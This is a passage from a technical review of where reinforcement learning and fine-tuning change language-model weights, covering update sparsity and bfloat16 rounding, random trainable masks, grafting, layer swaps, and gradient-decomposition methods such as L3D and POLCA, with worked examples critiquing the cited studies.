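Zhu and colleagues explain the sparse updates in three steps, the last of which is rounding. First, reinforcement learning limits how each update changes the model's policy, which is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers. The model learns from answers it wrote itself, so each update only shifts probability between answers that were already fairly likely. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can pull the model towards text it would almost never have written. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also clip each update, which limits how far it can change the probability of a token.

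The size of a policy change depends on the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction in weight space. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the new and old policies is about

½ΔᵀFΔ

If this is at most K, the length of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the lowest sensitivity among the directions in which the weights may move. If some of those directions barely affect the output, μ is close to zero and the limit is loose.

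Experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues support the idea that training on familiar data makes only small changes to a model. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Reinforcement learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sparse updates. The share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with an explicit KL divergence penalty and 68.8% without one, so the penalty made little difference.

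### Steering away from the principal weights

A limit on the policy change doesn't affect all directions equally. Suppose a model has two weights, with Fisher sensitivities of 100 and 1, and K is 0.005. The limit becomes

100a² + b² ≤ 0.01

where a and b are the changes to the two weights. The first weight can move by at most 0.01, but the second can move by 0.1. In the second step of their account, Zhu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's structure similarly steers updates away from sensitive directions.

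Measuring curvature in a large reasoning model takes too much computation, so the researchers used a substitute called principal weights. They found these by keeping only the leading singular directions of the original weight matrix and selecting the largest entries of the result. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply reduces reasoning performance. In the reinforcement learning runs, the changed weights included fewer principal weights and more initially small weights than expected by chance. The leading singular directions of the original matrices also rotated less than under supervised fine-tuning.

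But principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights, so their share of the changed weights could be low without any steering. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the effect of weight size is. It compares on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model guides it at every token, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, which used models with 8 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, distillation 51.6% and reinforcement learning 77.2%.

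They also give the overall share of changed weights in the matrices they analysed, and the proportion of these that were among the smallest 30% of the original weights. Together, these figures imply roughly the following:

| Training method | Smallest 30% of weights that changed | Other weights that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99% | 90% |
| On-policy distillation | 83% | 31% |
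| Reinforcement learning | 68% | 11% |

After reinforcement learning, small weights were about six times as likely as other weights to have changed. Shen and colleagues interpret the intermediate result for distillation as a relaxed form of the steering that Zhu and colleagues describe. Distillation also moved the weights considerably further than reinforcement learning, and that alone would push more changes past the rounding threshold.

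Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether the arrangement of a model's weights steers which ones training changes. They rearranged the weights without changing what the model computes. Two of the matrices in an attention layer act one after the other, so rotating the second can cancel a rotation of the first. They rotated these matrices in two layers of a model with 4 billion weights, also shuffled the attention heads in one of those layers, and then trained the model. In the two altered layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while in the other layers it stayed high.

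They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry determines where updates occur. The experiment shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but a rotation also changes which weights are small. For example, rotating the pair (0.02, 0.002) by 45 degrees gives two weights of about 0.016 and 0.013, ignoring signs. A change of 0.00003 to the small weight becomes a change of about 0.00002 to each of the new weights, and rounding hides both of these new changes. The experiment therefore can't distinguish geometry steering the updates from rounding hiding some of them.

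The rotation does give a reason to doubt that changed weights identify a mechanism. The model computed the same function before and after the rotation, but training the rotated model changed a different set of weights. Which weights change therefore depends partly on how the model happens to represent its computation.

### Why precision is an amplifier

Zhu and colleagues say that rounding, the third step, amplifies the pattern but doesn't cause it, because small changes still accumulate in the 32-bit copy of the weights. In an example from *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, the learning rate is 0.000003 and a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its bfloat16 value changes. That takes about 13 typical steps in the same direction.

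Over hundreds of steps, repeated updates of that size in the same direction will produce a visible change despite rounding. If a weight still looks unchanged after a long run, its updates must have been small or must have mostly cancelled out. But if the training software stores the weights only in bfloat16, any update too small to change the stored value is lost, so even repeated updates in the same direction may never have any effect.

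Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both copies at the moments when training machines send new weights to the machines that generate answers. For a model with 30 billion weights, they report how many weights changed between one transfer and the next:

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.43% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.61% |
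| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

FP16 shows more changes than bfloat16 because it uses more of its 16 bits for precision. The underlying update is the same in every row, so the sparsity comes almost entirely from rounding. These figures cover only single transfers, but more weights change visibly over a whole run. The result also held at other scales, with at least 98% of the bfloat16 weights staying the same between transfers in four models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

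By the tenth transfer, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier transfer, even though fewer than 8% of the model's weights could have changed by then. This fits the idea that training consistently favors certain weights, but small weights would also reappear often because their changes show up more easily.

"Amplifier" fairly describes how rounding affects a long run, but it may understate how much of the measured sparsity depends on the number format. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Shenfeld and others in which most of the sparsity disappeared with 32-bit storage, while task performance did not improve. To measure the steering separately from rounding, researchers could compare the 32-bit weight differences and report how unevenly their squared magnitude is spread.

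### Training a random 1% of the weights

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested whether it matters which weights are trained. Before training, they randomly selected 1% of the weights in every matrix of a Qwen2.5 model, then trained only those and froze the rest. They repeated this with 20 random selections, or masks, on math problems and on sorting names alphabetically. With nearly all the masks, the model did at least as well as when all its weights were trained.

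Nearly all the masks succeeded despite having few weights in common, which is evidence against a single privileged subnetwork. The overlap between two masks, measured as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either, was about 0.005. Adewuyi and colleagues present this low overlap as evidence in itself, but any two independent masks of 1% would have about the same overlap, since they share about 0.01% of all weights and together cover about 1.99%.

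They then reduced the number of trainable weights further, using five masks at each level. The figures here are for the larger of their two model sizes, which has 1.5 billion weights. The last column is the number of trainable weights multiplied by the learning rate.

| Trainable share | Trainable weights | Learning rate | Performance relative to full training | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 billion | 0.000001 | – | 1,500 |
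| 1% | 15 million | 0.0001 | Similar or better | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 0.001 | Similar, at worst slightly lower | 1,500 |
| 0.05% | 770,000 | 0.001 | Similar, at worst slightly lower | 770 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.004 | Much lower | 600 |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | 0.01 | Collapse | 150 |

The product of the learning rate and the number of trainable weights suggests a simple explanation for the higher learning rates, which Adewuyi and colleagues call a puzzle. AdamW moves each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If all weights are about equally useful, a hundredth of them must each move a hundred times as far to have the same effect on the output. The successful runs fit this rule fairly well. Keeping the product at 1,500 with only 15,000 weights would require a learning rate of 0.1, which is probably larger than most of the weights themselves. Training may collapse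 because each trainable weight would have to change too much.

A higher learning rate also reduces the effect of rounding. A step of 0.0001 immediately changes any weight smaller than about 0.03, whereas steps of 0.000001 have to accumulate before they change most weights. Random masks may therefore succeed partly because they are used with higher learning rates, which produce steps large enough to change weights stored in bfloat16.

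The location of the trainable weights still matters to some extent. Confining them to the first or last layer gave worse results than a random mask with the same number of trainable weights, in every combination of model and task. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trainable, not which ones, but their evidence supports this only for masks that cover every matrix evenly.

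Zhu and colleagues also included a random mask when they tested their own account. They trained different subsets of a model with 1.5 billion weights and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests:

| Trainable weights | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
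| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The principal weights did worst, as the steering account predicts, but rounding would also slow learning in a set of mostly large weights. The selected 74% had a small and uncertain advantage over the random 74%, scoring 0.9 points higher after 320 steps and 1.5 points higher after 500. Nearly all of the 1.5-point difference came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The two masks had the same score on MATH-500, and the random mask was slightly ahead on a third test.

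Random masks had already worked in supervised fine-tuning. According to Adewuyi and colleagues, J. Xu and J. Zhang reported in 2024 that training a random 0.001% of a model's weights could match full fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, though it required higher learning rates. In vision, other researchers found that random sparse networks did worse than those chosen by repeated pruning. One likely reason is that pruning deletes weights from the network, while fine-tuning with a mask leaves the untrained weights at their pretrained values.

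The reinforcement learning result needs testing on a larger scale. Adewuyi and colleagues used models with at most 1.5 billion weights, all from one family, and trained them for only 100 to 150 steps. In runs this short, part of the gain may come from simple changes such as giving the answer in the required format. Masked training also collapsed more often than full training. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that masked training causes more forgetting, because random masks include principal weights, but they did not test this.

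### The Fisher-information argument

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result with the same Fisher information matrix that limits the policy change. They assume that each step is small and that only a small number of directions, r, have much effect on the policy. They also assume that no single weight dominates any of these directions. More precisely, in a model with d weights, the largest entry of each direction, scaled to length 1, is at most a modest multiple of 1/√d.

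If this holds, a random subset with many more than r weights can reproduce almost any useful policy change. In the example of the 100 weights that must sum to 1, full training moves each weight by 0.01, but moving any ten by 0.1 has the same effect. If the output depended on one particular weight, a random tenth of the weights would exclude it 90% of the time.

The assumption that no weight dominates is therefore essential, but Adewuyi and colleagues say it is difficult to verify rigorously. It also conflicts somewhat with the assumption of small steps. In the example, moving ten weights by 0.1 produces a change whose squared length is ten times that of the full update. The extra movement lies in directions assumed not to affect the output, but that assumption becomes less certain as the changes grow.

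To estimate r, they saved the gradient at each of 150 training steps and found an effective rank of about 44. But, as in the forum post about the digit classifier, the effective rank can't exceed the number of saved gradients, however many directions the task needs. An effective rank of 44 also doesn't explain where performance breaks down. In the smaller model, performance fell sharply at about 49,000 trainable weights, more than a thousand times the effective rank.

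The proof also wrongly treats the largest of the remaining Fisher eigenvalues as no greater than their average, when the largest must be at least as large as the average. Unimportant directions may therefore affect the policy more than the proof allows. The general idea remains plausible because it accounts for both the success of random masks and the need for larger changes, but the argument does not prove that random masks must work.

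### Why runs overlap although random masks succeed

Full training can change the same weights in every run even if changing many others would also have worked. Suppose an output depends equally on ten weights, five with a value of 0.02 and five with a value of 0.002. A new behaviour appears once their stored bfloat16 values have risen by a total of at least 0.0001.

Full training moves all ten weights up at the same rate. When each has moved by 0.00003, rounding still hides the changes to the five large weights, but the five small ones have visibly risen by a total of 0.00015, and the behaviour appears. Every run therefore visibly changes the same five weights, so the overlap between runs is 100%. But training only one of the large weights also produces the behaviour, because its first visible step is 0.00012. That weight has to move further, so it needs a higher learning rate or more steps.

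The overlap between seeds thus shows which weights ordinary training tends to change visibly, while the random masks show which weights can be enough for learning. Real runs overlap less than those in the example because their data and random choices differ. The preference for certain weights may come from their size, the steering that Zhu and colleagues propose, or both.

In the example, the five changed weights produce the new behaviour in the fully trained model, since restoring their old values would remove it. But they stand out only because they are small, and before training they contributed less to the output than the large weights did. To find out which changed weights a real model's new behaviour depends on, researchers have to move only some of them between the original and fine-tuned models, as in grafting, and compare the result with that of moving a random selection of the other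 changed weights.

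## Transplanting and reverting parts of a fine-tuned model

With a model's original weights θ₀ and its fine-tuned weights θ₁, a researcher can build any mixture of the two. Copying part of the weight difference into the original model, as in the transplanting test, shows whether that part is sufficient for the new behaviour. Reverting resets part of the fine-tuned model to its old weights and tests whether that part is necessary. Let γ be a mask, which has a 1 for every weight in the chosen part and a 0 for every other weight. The two mixtures are

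copying: θ₀ + γΔW

reverting: θ₁ − γΔW

where the mask multiplies each weight's change separately. Since θ₁ = θ₀ + ΔW, reverting one part gives exactly the same model as copying all the rest. A part is therefore unnecessary whenever the rest is sufficient, and this leaves open what the part could do alone.

Suppose that fine-tuning raises two weights, a and b, from 0 to 1, and that a new behaviour appears when a + b reaches a threshold. Copying a alone and reverting a alone both give a total of 1:

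| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a alone | Behaviour appears | No behaviour |
| Revert a alone | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears |

The weight a changes by the same amount and supplies half the total whether the threshold is 1 or 2. With a threshold of 1, the weights are redundant, so a is sufficient but not necessary, while with a threshold of 2 it is necessary but not sufficient. With a threshold of 1, reverting one weight at a time would miss both weights, just as single ablations understated the redundant heads in Ye's sorting transformers.

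### Grafting a few thousand weights

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced grafting, which copies selected parameters from a fine-tuned model into the original model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they then searched for a small mask, or selection of parameters, that would transfer the new skill to the original model.

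Gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the search let each entry vary between 0 and 1. It started from the 0.001% of weights that had moved most during fine-tuning. Each weight in this set had the mask value 1 − σ(S), and every other weight had the value σ(S), where σ is the sigmoid function and S is an adjustable number for each weight. Every S started so low that σ(S) was almost 0, so raising a weight's S removed it from the set or added it. The search took 100 steps to lower the grafted model's loss on the task, while the original and fine-tuned weights stayed fixed.

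The final masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. With the larger training sets, the average score fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on sentence-pair tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues report that the grafts recover more than 95% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, although three of the 13 grafts recovered only 93 to 94% with the smaller training sets.

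As with the rank-1 models of Cai and colleagues, this ratio includes accuracy that needs no fine-tuning. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task where guessing gives about 50%, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. The graft therefore recovered 96% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy but only 91% of its improvement over guessing, which is still a lot for so few weights.

Small masks made of the weights that changed most did much worse than learned masks of the same size. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the weights that change a lot are neither a compact set nor closely connected to the task. Still, many of them remained in the final masks, so they made a reasonable shortlist for the search. For a model that had learned eight tasks together, the search found small grafts without this shortlist, starting from an empty mask.

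The search fitted the learned masks to the task, which gave them an advantage but also makes them harder to interpret. Learning which weights to delete can adapt a language model about as well as fine-tuning does, so learning which weights to replace is also a form of training. The search may find a combination of changes that works on its own even if the fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it. Resetting those weights to their pretrained values in the fine-tuned model would test whether it does.

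The original weights outside the mask were essential. When the researchers set them to zero without retraining, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed.

Training only one part of a model can succeed even when ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put the skill in that part. BitFit, which trains only a model's biases (the constants that its layers add to their outputs), scored 87.8% on QNLI, almost as much as full fine-tuning. But copying only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model did not produce good grafts.

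Whether a small graft exists also depends on the optimiser. The successful grafts came from models trained with SGD. In models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the search found no good small graft unless training had penalised how far the weights moved. The two optimisers reached similar accuracy, so the difference lies in how they spread the change over the weights.

Even a good graft doesn't reproduce every effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models were often overconfident, and the grafts were much less so. On sentence-pair tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.2 percentage points for the fine-tuned models and 3.6 for the grafts. Fine-tuning's changes to the other 99.99% of the weights apparently raised confidence more than accuracy.

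### Even change with a concentrated effect

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) swapped whole layers between two versions of a 64-layer coding model with 32 billion weights. Both started from the same weights and learned to solve competition problems through reinforcement learning. One was rewarded when its programs passed tests with short inputs. The other's programs also had to pass tests with long inputs, which slow programs cannot process in time.

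On hard problems, the two versions succeeded about equally often, but the loosely tested version wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, and the strictly tested version wrote more that gave wrong answers.

The weight difference in this study is between these two versions, not between a model before and after fine-tuning. It is not low-rank. The ten strongest singular directions hold only 10 to 19% of the energy in each layer, although in a random 5,000 by 5,000 matrix they would hold less than 1%. The squared difference is also nearly uniform across layers 2 to 63, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above average. Only the first two layers are well below average.

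The effects of swapping layers were far less even. The shares of squared change in this table are approximate, because they assume a uniform spread:

| Layers swapped | Share of the squared change | Share of the shift in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | A quarter or slightly less | Almost none |
| 16–47 | Half | All |
| 24–31 | An eighth | About half |
| 48–63 | A quarter | Almost none |

This is unusually good evidence because the change is spread evenly across the layers, which controls for its size. The first 16 layers have nearly twice as much squared change as layers 24 to 31, but swapping them had almost no effect. The experiment also shows that the middle changes are sufficient for the shift and the outer ones are unnecessary. This is because putting the strict version's middle layers into the loose version gives the same model as putting the loose version's outer layers into the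 strict one.

Layers 24 to 36 changed slightly more than the rest, and they overlap with the most effective layers, so the amount of change gives some information about which layers matter. But the difference is too small to have predicted that the outer half of the network would barely matter.

Some of the even spread may be accidental. Two runs with the same reward would also end with different weights, because their training samples differ, and measuring that difference would show how much of the spread is due to the reward. The whole difference between the loose and strict versions does contain the behaviour, however. When Zheng and colleagues started from the loose version's weights and moved them twice the distance to the strict version's, in the same direction, the resulting model wrote even fewer programs that exceeded the limits than the strict version did. On the 141 problems both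 models solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict version's on average.

The layer swaps locate only this trade-off. Every mixture of layers solved between 33 and 37% of the hard problems, so the experiment shows which layers determine how the model fails but doesn't show where it works out a program.

### Changes in attention and estimates of importance

Researchers can also look for changes in a model's internal activity instead of its weights. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They used KL divergence to measure how much each attention head's distribution of attention over the text had changed, then averaged the results within each layer.

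Li and colleagues also used attribution patching to estimate the importance of every connection between components in the fine-tuned models. For the comparison input, they used corrupted text without the words that matter most for the task, such as "tedious" in a film review. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer. The layers whose attention had changed most were often not those with the highest totals. They describe the two measures as only weakly correlated but don't give a coefficient.

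The study found a mismatch between changes in attention and these importance scores. Because the scores are themselves estimated from gradients, the mismatch doesn't show that gradients fail to identify important components.

The researchers tested the top 400 connections directly by replacing their contributions with those from corrupted text. This lowered performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections. The result supports the selection as a group, but it doesn't test the totals for individual layers, on which the comparison with attention depends.

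Some mismatch is expected anyway, because the scores measure everything the finished model needs for the task, including abilities from pretraining, while the attention measure covers only what changed during fine-tuning. In the toy network g·h(x), the circuit h would be important but unchanged. The scores also include feed-forward blocks, which have no attention patterns.

Attention can also change in a layer whose weights stay the same. If fine-tuning altered only the first layer, every later layer would receive different inputs and might distribute its attention differently. Internal vectors can drift in the same way, with each layer adding to the changes before it. In all four models, the vectors changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, but this alone doesn't show that fine-tuning acted mainly there.

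Li and colleagues also tried freezing components during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a second, very different task. When they froze the components that scored high on both tasks, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine comparisons. This suggests that the scored components matter for the second task. But freezing any part of a model limits the damage fine-tuning can do, so a comparison with freezing randomly chosen components would be more convincing.

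### Keeping or resetting parts of an image model

Some researchers describe a weight change in words. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) tested such descriptions on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space and can classify an image by finding the closest caption. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image network on synthetic financial charts and on photographs of flowers, land and aircraft.

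The descriptions cover the value and output matrices of each attention head, which together determine what information the head passes on. The method multiplies the two matrices, subtracts the product before fine-tuning from the product after it, and keeps the two leading output directions of the difference. It then looks for phrases with similar directions in the shared space.

After the team trained the model on charts, 41 of its 96 heads had a direction that matched a financial phrase. When the team instead trained it on the same images with unrelated captions, no head did. These matches therefore depend on the captions as well as the images.

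The team had predicted that these describable changes would turn out to do little. Resetting them would barely affect accuracy, and keeping only them would recover at most a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. The second prediction failed in all five settings. In this table, every percentage after the second column is a share of the gain in accuracy:

| Images | Accuracy before and after | Value and output changes kept alone | Value and output changes reset: loss | Feed-forward changes kept alone | Feed-forward changes reset: loss |
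|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 81% | 0% | 99% | 2% |
| Flowers | 78.7%, 99.0% | 55% | 7% | 86% | 24% |
| Satellite | 47.0%, 97.7% | 87% | 2% | 96% | 5% |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 43% | 14% | 68% | 29% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7%, 97.4% | 44% | 11% | 81% | 45% |

In every case, keeping only one group of changes recovered far more accuracy than resetting that group lost, so the groups do not each add a fixed amount to accuracy. On charts, a researcher who ran only the reset test on the value and output matrices would conclude that fine-tuning had achieved nothing in them, although those changes alone raise accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%.

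Much of this gap comes from measuring accuracy. The margin, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any wrong class, changes more gradually. Resetting the value and output matrices left accuracy on charts unchanged but lowered the average margin from 7.6 to 6.1.

Liao and colleagues also tested the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes. When each of the three groups of changes is kept alone, the amounts they recover add up to 130 to 218% of the gain in accuracy but only 84 to 112% of the gain in margin. The groups therefore seem to make largely separate contributions to the margin. The accuracy total exceeds 100% because one group is often enough to put the right class on top, as with the two weights and a threshold of 1.

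The choice of weights also mattered. The value and output matrices contain a sixth of the weights that the team compared in each layer. Keeping their changes recovered 48 to 82% of the improvement in loss, whereas keeping the changes to a random sixth recovered 26 to 61%. In each setting, keeping the value and output changes recovered more than any of the ten random selections. The query and key matrices have just as many weights, but keeping their changes recovered less than the random selections every time.

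These comparisons match the number of weights but not the size of their changes. On charts, at least, the sizes were similar, with each type of matrix changing by only 0.6 to 0.9% of its original norm. This is another case where fairly even changes had uneven effects.

As a more specific test, the team then deleted the described directions. In models that kept only the attention changes in question, this lowered the recovered share of the gain by 8 to 74 percentage points more than deleting random directions from the same heads. But in the fully fine-tuned chart model, deleting all 56 matching directions lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. Of the chart patterns that the phrases named, the team could test six, and the deletion didn't selectively harm any of them.

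The deletions also remove everything a head writes along a direction, not just what fine-tuning added. On charts, that total was on average 28 times as strong as the change from fine-tuning, so the damage may come mainly from losing what the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment shows that the model uses these directions, but not that the phrases correctly describe what each one does.

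### Finding a fact and editing it

The best place to edit a fact in a language model may not be where the model computes it. Causal tracing, one method for locating a fact, corrupts the input, restores the model's internal vectors from an intact run at one place at a time, and measures how far each restoration brings back the right answer. Liao and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase and others (2023), which found that causal tracing does not necessarily predict where editing the weights will succeed.

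Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and layer 10 adds nothing to any answer. Restoring layer 5 brings back the answer, so causal tracing identifies layer 5. But editing layer 10 to add 4 to the score of "Rome" changes the answer to "Rome". All the weight change is then in layer 10, while layer 5 still retrieves the original fact.

Fine-tuning can leave the same pattern, so the model may compute its answer somewhere other than where the weights changed. Much of the change may also have no effect on the behaviour being studied, as in the outer layers of the coding model. It is still sensible to test the largest changes first. To show that these changes matter because of where they are, a researcher has to compare them with equally large changes elsewhere, copy as well as revert them, and measure margins as well as accuracy.

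## Methods that split gradients or weights into mechanisms

Before copying or reverting part of a model, a researcher has to choose the part. A gradient averaged over many examples can be a poor way to choose it, because examples that use the same part may have opposing gradients that cancel in the average.

Suppose a model estimates delivery times with two weights, one for addresses in town and the other for addresses in the country. It has settled on 2 hours for every town delivery and 5 hours for every country delivery. With the loss ½(estimate − actual time)², four deliveries give these gradients:

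| Delivery | Estimate | Actual time | Gradient (town weight, country weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Town | 2 | 3 | (−1, 0) |
| Country | 5 | 3 | (0, 2) |
| Country | 5 | 7 | (0, −2) |

The average gradient is (0, 0), although every estimate depends on one of the two weights. The individual gradients lie along two lines and show which deliveries share a weight. Xu used the same idea at a coarser level, with a separate gradient for each arithmetic task.

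Even if a researcher keeps the gradients separate, their leading singular directions may not match the individual mechanisms. Suppose that one mechanism produces gradients along (1, 0) and another produces gradients along (0.6, 0.8). Each example uses only one mechanism, all the gradients have length 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The leading singular direction is then (0.89, 0.45), which has 80% of the energy but lies halfway between the two mechanisms' directions. A researcher who instead looks for two directions such that each gradient lies along only one of them will find (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

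### A few directions for each example

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, turn this search for sparsely used directions into a method, which they call L3D. They apply it to a finished model and repeat four steps:

1. Run the model on one example and on another chosen at random. The output for the random example becomes the reference output.
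2. Measure how far the first output is from the reference, and compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. The distance is a squared error for numerical outputs and a KL divergence for probabilities.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix, which gives a score for each candidate direction in weight space. Keep the largest tenth of the scores in the batch, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero.
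4. Rebuild the gradient from the remaining scores with another learned matrix, and adjust both matrices to reduce the error.

If D is the distance, the aim is

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

where V_in computes the scores, Λ removes all but the largest, and the columns of V_out are the directions, which the paper calls subnetworks. Each direction can extend over several weight matrices, but its part in each matrix must have low rank. This saves memory, and the researchers also expect a circuit that handles only a few features to have a lower rank than the whole model.

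Because the reference is not the correct answer, the gradient can be informative even when the model fits its data perfectly. If every town delivery took 2 hours and every country delivery took 5, a model that predicted these times exactly would have ordinary loss gradients of zero. Comparing a town estimate with a country estimate would still give (−3, 0), and the reverse comparison would give (0, 3). L3D therefore measures what a finished model is sensitive to, regardless of how large its gradients were during training.

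The first tests of the method used small networks for which the researchers knew what the separate circuits should be. Each input was active in 5% of examples, and the networks had to share their hidden units between inputs.

| Task | Directions allowed | Error in rebuilding the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 5 inputs through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% |
| Mix 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
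| Square 5 inputs, using 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% |

In all three networks, each direction matched the circuit for a single input. In the mixing task, the directions also showed how strongly each input contributed to each output, with a squared correlation of 0.92 between the recovered and true values. The paper attributes much of the 32% error to its choice of settings, because keeping a tenth of the scores allowed only half a direction per example on average.

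The table shows cases where the number of directions equalled the number of circuits. With only three directions for the squaring task, L3D found three of the five circuits. Having too many directions seems less harmful. L3D had eight directions available for a network with 30 inputs that were active in six fixed groups of five. It found one direction for each group and left two unused. Rank-1 directions rebuilt the gradients almost as well as rank-5 directions, although a circuit for five inputs should have rank 5, so the rank needed to describe the gradients may understate a circuit's complexity.

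Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights along the directions. In the copying network, a large enough move switched off the circuit for one input with little effect on the others. In the squaring network, moving along a direction mainly changed the matching output, although very large moves began to affect other outputs. These results are causal evidence that the directions are specific, and a control using random directions of the same length would strengthen that evidence.

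The results for larger models are more tentative. The researchers split one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on children's stories, into 100 directions. The error was 40% of the gradients' length, or 16% of their squared length. Many of the directions had a recognisable role. One mattered most after a character's speech began with "Thank", where the next word is usually "you". A low error doesn't guarantee a meaningful split, though. For a block of an image classifier, the error was only 23%, but 40% of the directions were never active and many of the others were harder to interpret.

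For these larger models, the researchers used gradients to choose the examples and words that illustrate each direction. The descriptions therefore reflect the model's local sensitivity and don't show the effect of an intervention. L3D relies on the same local approximation as attribution patching, so it could miss a gate that is fully open. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may fail for some circuits, and suspect that it works as well as it does because large models have more weights than they need.

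### Grouping examples that improve together

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) applies a similar idea to the course of training. Its method, POLCA, estimates how much each example's loss changed because the weights moved along a particular direction.

They choose the directions by computing the sharpest direction of the loss at regular intervals, each time excluding those already chosen. They discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss over all of training, because the weights may merely oscillate along sharp directions, as Song and colleagues found.

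For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss over a short stretch of training is approximately

(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose that the weights move 0.1 along b, and that the slope is −2 for one example and 2 for another. The movement lowers the first loss by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, so the average loss doesn't change. Adding up these changes over time gives one curve per example for each direction. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves are similar.

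The researchers tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. POLCA found clusters made up almost entirely of digits that needed a carry. The last column shows the number of clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", a change in the curve that comes after the overall loss has levelled off.

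| How the loss was divided | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 51% | 0% |
| Among the 50 largest weights | 79% | 2% |
| Among random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Among the sharpest directions | 97% | 36% |

With random digits, 45% of sums carry into the tens place and about half carry into the hundreds place, so a cluster with 51% carries shows almost no separation. Dividing the loss among random directions already reaches 90%, so most of the improvement comes from following each example along separate directions, and choosing the sharpest directions adds little. The 90% and 97% are also the best results from clusterings along many directions, so POLCA had more chances to find a good cluster than a single clustering of the undivided loss did.

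The sharpest directions have a much clearer advantage in finding hidden breakthroughs. But the test for a breakthrough finds the moment when a curve's rate of change shifts most and checks whether that moment comes after step 1,000 on average. Every curve has such a moment, even if the shift is gentle, so the percentages reflect how late the changes came more than how sudden they were.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a language model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase. A description counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster at one of four word positions. This standard is fairly lenient, so random directions might also produce some describable clusters.

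Along one direction, the researchers found two clusters whose curves tended to move in opposite directions, which an average hides because the changes cancel out. One cluster contained phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list.

POLCA groups data and does not test components. Its curves are based on the movements the weights actually made during training, so they measure more than static sensitivity. But the finished model may not use a direction for carrying, even if the loss on carries fell along it during training. A causal test could remove the total movement along that direction from the finished model and check whether the model then fails on sums with carries but still gets other sums right. As a control, the test could remove an equal amount of movement along other directions.

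### Splitting the weights by what can be removed

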